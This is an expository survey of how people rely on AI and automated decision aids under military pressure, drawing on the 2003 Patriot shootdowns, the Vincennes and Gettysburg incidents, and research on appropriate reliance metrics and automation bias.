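# How people use AI advice and augmented cognition in strategic and military decisions

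## Advice, machines and decisions under strategic pressure

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used simpler predecessors in air defence since the 1980s, and newer versions help staffs find targets, sift intelligence and weigh plans. The person who receives such advice can err by following it when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. Both errors also occur in hospitals and cockpits. In war, they can kill people within minutes, and an enemy may be trying to cause them.

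On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery had to judge whether an object on their display was hostile. Patriot is a ground-based system of radar, computers and missiles. Its computer had already classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary. They fired at the object, which was a British Tornado jet, and killed both airmen aboard.

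A junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that several things had gone wrong together, including the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the radar with a friendly code. The British board of inquiry also faulted the computer's classification criteria, which were generic and too loose for the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired on the computer's mistaken classification. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence and no breach of the rules.

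Patriot's software applied criteria that engineers had written in advance, and few people today would call it AI. But the crew, like users of newer systems, had an answer on the screen and hardly any way to check it.

They were also under strategic pressure, the combination of little time, very high stakes and an opponent who adapts and deceives. The time pressure and the stakes are plain in the Tornado case, where the crew might have been killed if they had held fire. An earlier disaster shows more clearly how an opponent adds to the difficulty. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone on board. The ship's captain had less than five minutes to decide, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The airliner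 was flying in a civil air corridor and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use. In his endorsement of the report, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both signs little weight because an attacker could send the same code, or none, and would probably prefer to fly in the corridor if that confused his target.

That reasoning is sound up to a point. A reassuring signal loses value once an enemy knows that it reassures, and a classifier's past accuracy likewise becomes a weaker guide once the enemy has learned what it lets through. But an officer who discounts every innocent sign will end up treating every unknown aircraft as hostile. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, reports that other captains on the scene had correctly judged the contact to be a commercial airliner.

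### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice, and researchers can measure it by comparing decisions made with and without that advice. The two usually rise and fall together, but they diverged in Iraq within days of the Tornado's loss.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, gives an insider's account in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement mode on automatic. Then radar interference produced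 a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed it to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F-18.

Reliance had barely changed even though trust had fallen, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement by hand. A commander who doubted the computer still had to use it. The Air Force later withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and reliance dropped to almost nothing regardless of how much crews trusted the system.

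In the Vincennes case, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, worked out from his own radar that the contact was an airliner. He kept this to himself, Cox writes, because he assumed that the cruiser's far more advanced Aegis system, which combines radar tracking and weapons control, gave its crew a better picture. He had received no contrary assessment from Aegis, so he was deferring to advice he only imagined. A questionnaire about trust would have detected his confidence in Aegis, but it would have missed the officers' reliance in the F-18 case, because they had begun to doubt the system they were using.

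### What is the case, and what to do

Hawley breaks an air-defence engagement into a series of questions: what the object is, whose it is, whether it is hostile, whether it is a valid target, and whether to fire. The early questions are mostly about facts and the last is about what to do, and a machine helps differently with each kind.

A judgement of fact, such as whether Flight 655 was an Airbus, can be checked afterwards, so engineers can test a classifier on known cases and count its errors. A choice of action also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which no sensor measures. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *A* the loss from holding fire against a real attacker, and *B* the loss from shooting down an innocent aircraft. Firing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, when *p* is greater than *B* / (*A*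 + *B*). This threshold is 50 per cent for someone who counts the two losses as equal, and 10 per cent for someone who thinks losing the ship is nine times worse than shooting down an innocent aircraft. Software can improve the estimate of *p*, but *A* and *B* come from law, policy and conscience. A machine that recommends "engage" has somebody's values for *A* and *B* built in, whether or not the officer can see them.

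Even *p* is harder to get right than a good test score suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in the 2003 campaign. A classifier that caught all nine missiles and mislabelled one friendly flight in a thousand would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

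When the US Navy built an experimental decision-support system in response to the Vincennes disaster, it had to consider whether the system should present facts or recommend actions. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, contrast command displays, which tell the user what to do without giving reasons, with status displays, which show what the system knows about the situation. They chose mainly status displays. Officers who tried early versions wanted the raw data before they would decide to engage. An officer who is told only to engage has to work out the reasons before agreeing, which uses up the time the recommendation was supposed to save.

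Military rules link the two kinds of question again. The design of the Navy prototype drew on an analysis of ships' command teams (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*), which found that officers chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. Once a contact is labelled "hostile", most of the choice has been made. On the Vincennes, even a provisional label would have been enough. In his endorsement, the chairman noted that if the crew had not mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. So a machine that answers only the factual question can still, in effect, decide whether the ship fires.

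### From the operator to the head of government

A console operator, at the lowest level of decision-making, has seconds or a minute to judge one track, often with little outside help. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Nearly all of the operator's work is identifying the object on the screen.

A commander such as a ship's captain may have a few minutes to decide, while a planning staff may have hours or days. Commanders have more information than operators, but it reaches them second-hand. The captain of the Vincennes asked for an update on track number 4474, which he took to be the approaching aircraft, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of 4474, Cox explains, but the computer had since reassigned that number to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. The approaching aircraft was an airliner,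 and it was climbing. The chairman thought no captain in battle could double-check every such report, and he concluded that the captain had acted reasonably.

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles and shot one of them down. The ship's identification system and tactical data link had both been failing, and the people on watch did not know that the identification system was out, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators still found that the captain had enough information to avoid the error, and they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose.

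A head of government deciding whether to use force at all usually has days or weeks and a small circle of advisers, though a warning of nuclear attack could shrink that to minutes. By then many people have handled the evidence, and much of it concerns what another government intends, which nobody can verify the way they can verify an aircraft's type. The leader's question is also much more about what to do than the operator's is. The operator has only a minute partly because leaders and senior commanders settled some of the problem long in advance, when they approved the rules of engagement or decided whether a battery may run in automatic mode.

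### How experts decide quickly

Psychologists commonly separate intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberation, which is slow, effortful and step-by-step. The distinction is useful but simplified, since most real decisions mix the two and a quick judgement may rest on years of careful study. Deliberation can also go wrong, and more of it does not always help. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, a report for the US Air Force, the psychologist Klein (1997) cites an experiment in which experienced naval officers did worse after training to scan all the evidence systematically than when they looked only at the items they needed.

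Klein's account of fast expertise began with a study of fire commanders. He and two colleagues examined more than 30 difficult incidents, in which the commanders made over 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute. The commanders said they had not compared any options, although the researchers had expected them to compare a few.

Klein calls his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person recognizes a situation as a familiar type, and this recognition gives them expectations of what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter, sensible goals and a usual response. They may then imagine carrying out that response in the current situation. If it works in their imagination, they act. If it has a flaw, they try to repair it, and they turn to the next most typical response only if the repair fails. They look for the first workable option, which may not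 be the best one. When the situation is unclear, they may build a story to fit the facts, as when officers explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter searching for its ship.

The evidence for the model is fairly good. In one test, 16 skilled chess players said aloud the first move that came to mind in each of four positions. Grandmasters had rated 41 of those 64 moves as playable, but only about one in six of all the legal moves. In another test, cutting the time per move from over two minutes to about six seconds raised the blunder rate of middling players from 11 to 25 per cent, while the experts' rate stayed at 7 or 8 per cent. In interviews about 78 decisions in naval air-defence incidents, officers described comparing options in only 4 per cent. The interview figure is weaker evidence than the chess results because it depends on what officers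 remembered and could put into words.

Klein also sets limits on the model. Recognition suits experienced people with little time, shifting conditions and ill-defined goals. Comparing options makes more sense for novices, people with time to spare, and anyone who has to justify a choice to others or needs the best answer available. These limits matter in war because an enemy, unlike a fire, can fake a familiar pattern. Experience is also scarcer among top leaders, since hardly any head of government has been through enough grave crises to learn what a typical one looks like.

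People can also distort evidence to fit the situation they think they recognize. The crew of the Vincennes came to believe that a climbing airliner was diving at them, and the admiral who led the investigation concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

The Navy prototype was meant to support this way of thinking without automating it. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers no longer had to remember whether a contact had been climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against each assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams, who each worked through two simulated scenarios with the system and two without. With it, the teams identified more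 of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and did less talking to clarify the situation. However, the sample was small, the designers ran the test themselves, and they could not tell which parts of the display had helped. The system also showed its own assessment of whether each contact was a threat, and an officer who relies even partly on that assessment to recognise an attack can no longer check it independently.

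## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

To measure how much a machine's advice changed someone's judgement, a researcher has to know what that person thought before seeing the advice. In the standard experiment, the participant therefore judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used some version of it.

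In a typical study, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), about 300 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI classifier's verdict, and could then change the answer and the rating. The researchers chose this task partly because people working alone get only about 55 per cent of the reviews right. Participants with so little skill have no strong reason to prefer their first answer to the classifier's.

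Asking people for an answer before showing them advice can affect the result, because someone who has just committed to an answer may want to defend it. It also differs from work at a console, where an officer often sees the machine's label before forming a view. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, for example, had no earlier judgement of their own to compare with the computer's. Some experimenters show the advice from the start and compare people who get it with people who do not. This is closer to console work, but because it only measures differences between the groups, experimenters cannot tell which individuals changed their minds.

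### Weight on advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers often report the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an analyst first estimates that an enemy unit has 40 launchers, the system estimates 80, and the analyst settles on 50. The first two estimates differ by 40, and the analyst moved 10 towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes the weight greatly.

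It also doesn't show whether the analyst moved by the right amount. If the true number is 80, the analyst should have moved all the way to the system's estimate, and if it is 45, moving to 50 was too far. Over many cases, though, if the analyst's errors are independent of the system's and neither set tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is *V* / (*V* + *W*), where *V* is the variance of the analyst's errors and *W* that of the system's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the system's typical error is half the analyst's, *W* is a quarter of *V* and the best weight is 0.8. An analyst who averages 0.25 gives the advice too little weight in both cases. Independence matters because if both estimates rest on the same faulty report, no weighting will remove the error they share.

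### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

When a decision is yes-or-no, researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice, so they count cases instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

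An invented case shows what they miss. An officer called Adams classifies 100 aircraft as hostile or harmless. Alone, she gets 70 right, and the system gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 aircraft and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the system is right on 20 and Adams on 10. After seeing the system's advice, she switches to its answer on 22 of those 30 and keeps all her other answers.

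| | Adams follows the advice | Adams rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (20 aircraft) | 15 | 5 |
| Advice wrong (10 aircraft) | 7 | 3 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates, each calculated from one row of this table. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person switched when the advice was right. For Adams it is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person kept when the advice was wrong. For Adams it is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. A higher figure is better for both.

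The two rates leave out the 70 aircraft on which Adams and the system agreed from the start, because agreement alone is not evidence that the advice had any influence. Raees and Papangelis show that an older method, which includes these agreements, counts a person as over-relying whenever a wrong final answer matches wrong advice, even if the person had given that answer before seeing any advice. It would count 17 cases of over-reliance for Adams instead of 7. But because the two rates exclude agreements, they miss the harm in cases where the system confirms an officer's mistaken hunch and the officer might otherwise have waited for another radar sweep.

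Adams's final score is 60 + (20 × 0.75) + (10 × 0.3), or 78 aircraft right. That is better than the 70 she got on her own, but she would have got 80 by accepting the advice every time. A hypothetical colleague, Brown, starts from the same 30 disagreements and also switches 22 times, but he follows right advice 18 times and wrong advice only 4 times. His rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and he gets 84 right. The two officers have the same agreement and switch fractions.

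A single overall figure for reliance can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations built on examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (38 per cent of the time) than without them (40 per cent).

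According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count any pair of the two rates as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, a result known as human-AI synergy. For these 100 aircraft, that means 20 times relative AI reliance plus 10 times relative self-reliance must be more than 20. Brown passes with 24 and Adams fails with 18. The weights of 20 and 10 come from this set of aircraft, so the same two rates could pass on one task and fail on another.

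All these counts depend on knowing the right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have developed them mostly on classification tasks, which have right answers. A plan of attack drafted by a language model may be sound in some parts and foolish in others, and whether to adopt it depends partly on values, so "right advice, followed" is hard to define.

### Accuracy, base rates and costs

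An officer using an AI system does not know the correct answer when she decides whether to follow its advice. She may know how accurate the system is overall, but that figure does not settle the decision.

Suppose an alarm sounds for 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of all others. If 2 per cent of aircraft are hostile, then 1,000 aircraft include 20 hostile ones, and the alarm sounds for 19 of them and for 49 of the 980 harmless ones. An aircraft that sets off the alarm therefore has a 19 in 68 chance, or about 28 per cent, of being hostile. If half of the 1,000 aircraft are hostile, the alarm sounds for 475 hostile aircraft and 25 harmless ones, and the chance is 95 per cent. The alarm is equally accurate in both cases, but the chance changes because it depends on the base rate, the share of all aircraft that are hostile.

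Firing is justified when that probability exceeds the threshold introduced earlier, which is the harm of wrongly firing divided by the combined harm of wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire. If the commander rates the harm of wrongly firing at 4 and of wrongly holding fire at 1, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The officer should then hold fire after an alarm in the first sky, where the probability is 28 per cent, and fire in the second, where it is 95 per cent. At this threshold, an alarm justifies firing only where more than about 17 per cent of aircraft are hostile. If the ratings are reversed, the threshold drops to 0.2, and 28 per cent is enough to justify firing.

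An opponent can change these numbers. Choosing when to attack changes the base rate, and learning to evade the sensor lowers its 95 per cent detection rate. Suppose half the aircraft are hostile and the enemy learns to make the alarm miss half of the hostile ones. The chance that an aircraft is hostile when the alarm is silent then rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. An officer relying on the old test results cannot see this change on the screen.

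This example also shows a weakness in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common version, in which people rely appropriately when they agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. An officer in the first sky who applies the 0.8 threshold holds fire at all 68 alarms. Nineteen of those aircraft turn out to be hostile, so on this definition she has under-relied 19 times, even though holding fire was the better choice each time, given what she could know. It is fairer to define appropriate reliance as following advice when doing so has the better expected outcome and rejecting it when it does not. This definition is harder to apply, because a researcher has to work out which choice had the better expected outcome.

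### Two sources of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice when it differs from their own first judgement. For Adams this is 22 out of 30, or 73 per cent. The paper then compares the person with an ideal decider who sees the same case, first judgement and advice, and must choose between the two answers. The ideal decider knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind, but not which will prove right in this one.

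Suppose the radar picture was clear for 18 of the 30 aircraft in dispute and cluttered for the other 12. The system was right about 17 of the clear ones, and Adams was right about 9 of the cluttered ones. The ideal decider would follow the system when the picture is clear and trust Adams when it is cluttered. Four scores then matter:

- *R*, the benchmark, is the ideal decider's score: 60 + 17 + 9 = 86.
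- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the system and never following it: 80.
- *B* is what Adams in fact scored: 78.
- *R*ₘ is what the ideal decider would score if forced to follow the system as often as Adams did.

Adams over-relied on the system because she followed it on 22 aircraft, while the ideal decider follows it on 18. The last score, 84, is the expected score of an ideal decider who also had to follow the system 22 times. That decider would follow it on all the clear pictures and on 4 of the cluttered ones, where the system is right only a quarter of the time.

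Adams fell 8 aircraft short of the benchmark. Two of the 8 came from following the advice too often (86 − 84), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 6 came from following it on the wrong aircraft (84 − 78), which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments with different tasks, they divide both losses by *R* − *R*₀, the most that a combination of person and machine could gain over the better of the two alone. Here that gain is 6 aircraft, so the reliance loss is one third and the discrimination loss is 1. Brown, who scored 84 with the same number of switches, had no discrimination loss.

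The split helps a trainer decide what to teach. Teaching Adams to be more sceptical in general would recover about 2 aircraft at best, while teaching her that the system fails in clutter could recover all 8. The split also shows that her main problem was misjudging when to rely on the system, which explains why the older way of scoring gives conflicting results. She did worse than the system alone, which suggests that she relied on it too little, but she followed wrong advice more often than she rejected right advice (7 times against 5), which suggests that she relied on it too much.

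Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions with advice about as accurate as the participants themselves. Participants followed the advice more often than the ideal decider would have, but this lowered their performance very little, and discrimination loss made up most of the shortfall. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decider gained little by consulting the human, so the experiment was unlikely to find synergy whatever its participants did.

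The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice immediately. Those who committed first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. So the three-step procedure that researchers use to measure reliance also seems to change it, and the results may overstate how appropriately people will rely on advice when they see the machine's answer first.

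The method is hard to apply when every case is unique, as written reviews are, because nobody can observe how often the system is right on "cases of that kind". For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decider learn from the same answers it was scored on. This makes it nearly all-knowing, so the method counts some of the participants' bad luck as discrimination loss. The researchers report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together instead, but the exact size of the loss should be treated with some caution. The ideal decider also has only two options, whereas a real commander may be able to wait, warn the aircraft or send a fighter to look.

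### When participants could not have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), two of whom also worked on the benchmark, raise an objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that applies to much of this research. They argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed without saying what the best decision would have been, given the information the person had. Participants therefore need to know their options, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about the odds to work out which choice is best.

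Their illustration is an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80 per cent accuracy and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't learn how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure refers to, so even a perfect reasoner could not calculate the chance of a delay. If participants then follow some wrong predictions, the researchers have no grounds for calling this over-reliance.

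Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their framework could cover the tasks in 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of those 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and 3 more did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers paid participants by one rule and judged them by another, for instance by paying a flat fee but marking every wrong answer as a failure.

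The hotel-review experiment of Haduong and Smith, which was not in that sample, shows how the problem arises. The researchers chose reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time, but did not tell participants this. They also gave no feedback after two practice reviews, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. A participant who guessed that a working classifier is usually right would have followed it often and received a low score for relative self-reliance. That guess was reasonable, since the classifier scored 86 per cent in ordinary testing.

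The objection weakens claims that people are biased for or against algorithms. The studies that failed the information test include well-known ones by Logg and colleagues, who reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and by Dietvorst and colleagues, who studied people's reluctance to use imperfect algorithms. The study by Bansal and colleagues passed, although they used one rule to score answers and another to pay participants for them.

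Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are valid whether or not either group behaved rationally. If people who see explanations accept more wrong advice than people who do not, the explanations caused the difference. Participants can also be called biased if they followed advice despite decisive evidence against it. Someone who can see from a reliable instrument that the advice is wrong does not need a base rate to reject it.

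Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment that doesn't give participants the base rate partly measures how well their private beliefs happen to match the researcher's choice of cases. That seems right, even if supplying the rate makes the experiment less realistic because real officers rarely get one. The argument also applies to accident inquiries. An officer who knew a system's test accuracy but had no idea how many friendly aircraft were nearby could not have worked out how far to believe an alarm.

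People might instead learn the odds from experience if they found out after each decision whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found only 10 with any condition that gave such feedback. Patriot crews in 2003 also had few chances to learn from experience, with only nine real missile engagements in the whole campaign.

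## Automation bias: giving the machine too much weight

Automation bias is people's tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of checking for themselves. It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong machine advice, or omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

Either error can also happen without bias. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, an officer working alone is right 70 times, and she cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong. She will be right most often if she always follows it, so her deference is justified even though she will follow five wrong answers in every hundred. To call her biased, a researcher would have to show that she skipped a check worth making or gave too little weight to evidence against the system.

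An officer may also doubt a label but act on it because the rules of engagement require her to. She would do the same if a human lookout had supplied the label.

Complacency means paying too little attention to a system that has usually worked, whereas automation bias means giving its output too much weight in a decision. The two overlap in omission errors, because an operator who has stopped watching the gauges will miss any problem the alarm fails to detect.

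### Evidence from simulated cockpits

Much of the early research came from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both errors. They described automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The objection of Hullman and colleagues about missing base rates therefore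 largely does not apply to her design.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for the others. But a student who only followed the aid's prompts would have responded correctly to 88. The aided students caught between five and six of its twelve failures, but responded incorrectly to almost as many events that it had reported correctly.

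*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, reports similarly mixed results. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People may make commission errors because they use the machine's answer as a shortcut and never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and discount it when the computer disagrees. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 students a story that included both readings, so they didn't have to look for them. In the story, their aircraft's computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest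 airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check. This inference is reasonable but indirect. She made sure the students understood what both sources recommended, so her test could not detect someone who glances at a gauge without taking in the reading. The students also read exact reliability figures, which operators seldom have.

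Another of Skitka's studies suggests that some commission errors have little to do with machines. In a story about a nuclear power plant, a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor needed an emergency shutdown. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated that it did, especially when a real fault could have released radioactivity. Skitka calls this an action bias, though some of it may be sensible, since people should need less evidence to act when doing nothing could cause more harm. The same bias may also explain some of the cockpit errors, because the aid's wrong instructions were also instructions to act.

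Attention better explains omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. They saw automation bias and complacency as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. In Skitka's experiment, however, it is unclear where the spare attention went, because students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and rated the work as equally difficult.

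In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, typically in diagnosis and where the advice is hard to check. This challenged the view that over-reliance depends on juggling several tasks. They suggested that it depends instead on the mental load of the decision. They also reported that few studies had tested the bias for statistical significance against a control condition.

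*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. The researchers found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected these mistakes, though they had expected an effect. Correct alerts greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors.

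People may also check less because they feel the machine has taken over part of the responsibility. After the cockpit task, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors of both kinds, though some may have agreed in order to explain mistakes they had already made. Skitka then compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. A partner could have caught more failures or made each person feel less responsible. The pairs made about as many errors, although the second person also had multiplication problems to do.

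In the same experiment, telling people they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not reduce omission errors. If a shift of responsibility were the main cause, an explicit order to verify should have reduced errors more.

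Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, has mixed support. It would explain why people who answered before seeing the advice had lower reliance loss in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. In Skitka's engine story, the computer's warning came before the gauge readings, but people's choices did not shift towards the warning. A choice between two engines may be a poor test of anchoring, though, because people cannot choose an answer partway between them.

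The order in which people see good and bad advice may also affect how much they rely on an AI. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people relied more on an AI if its first suggestion was correct than if it was wrong. This looks more like a lasting first impression of the adviser than anchoring on a particular answer.

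### Why a better system can let more errors through

Making a system more accurate can increase the number of errors its operator misses. Suppose a classifier misidentifies 50 of every 1,000 aircraft and the operator catches 90 per cent of these mistakes, missing five. An improved version misidentifies only 10. But the operator now rarely sees a mistake, so he or she checks less and catches only 20 per cent, missing eight.

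In general, the number of uncaught errors is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of cases, *f* is the system's failure rate and *d* is the share of failures that the operator catches. In the example *f* fell to a fifth of its old value, but the uncaught share rose eightfold, from 10 to 80 per cent.

The operator may have good reason to check less. If a check catches any failure present, it is worth making when *f* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss from an uncaught failure and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs 1 and an uncaught failure costs 50. Each check then prevents an average loss of 2.5 with the old system and only 0.5 with the new one. If the operator checks 900 aircraft with the old system and 200 with the new one, three more failures get through, but the total cost of checks and uncaught failures falls from 1,150 to 600, so on these numbers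 she is not biased.

When the stakes are higher, checking can be worthwhile even if the system fails only once in 1,000 cases, for example if missing a failure is 5,000 times as bad as having to make a check. To decide whether to check, the operator also has to know the failure rate, which she learns largely by checking. Once she stops, she no longer sees the failures she would have caught, so the system seems more reliable than it is. An enemy can exploit this by waiting through a quiet period and then causing many failures at once.

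This account does not fully explain Skitka's results. Her students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They overestimated how often it failed, yet they still missed many of its failures. Because she compared having an aid with having none, her experiment cannot show what happens as an aid improves.

Much of this research used older, rule-based aids, but doctors using current AI seem to make similar errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

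Parakh and Feigh's experiment suggests that people may struggle to correct their reliance on AI even after they notice a failure. Twenty-six video-game players commanded a naval force, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Once a minute, they had 30 seconds to divide their aircraft between the two. Players changed their approach more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser, so their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. The sample was small, but a commander who makes this mistake could lose trust in a sound system and keep relying on a faulty one.

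### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three allied airmen. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Tornado case looks like a commission error, since the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew fired.

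Whether the Patriot crew gave the computer too much weight depends on what other information they had. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Its identification equipment failed, so the crew did not receive the signal that should have contradicted the computer. They had no instrument comparable to the accurate gauges that Skitka's students had, though they could have waited for more radar data.

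The missing signal was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. The Defense Science Board found that the military's identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Friendly flights also outnumbered enemy missiles by roughly 4,000 to 1. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in ten failed to answer and enemy missiles never answered, the odds would still be about 400 to 1 that a silent contact was friendly. The crew had other evidence, including the computer's classification, but they needed a great deal of it to overcome those odds.

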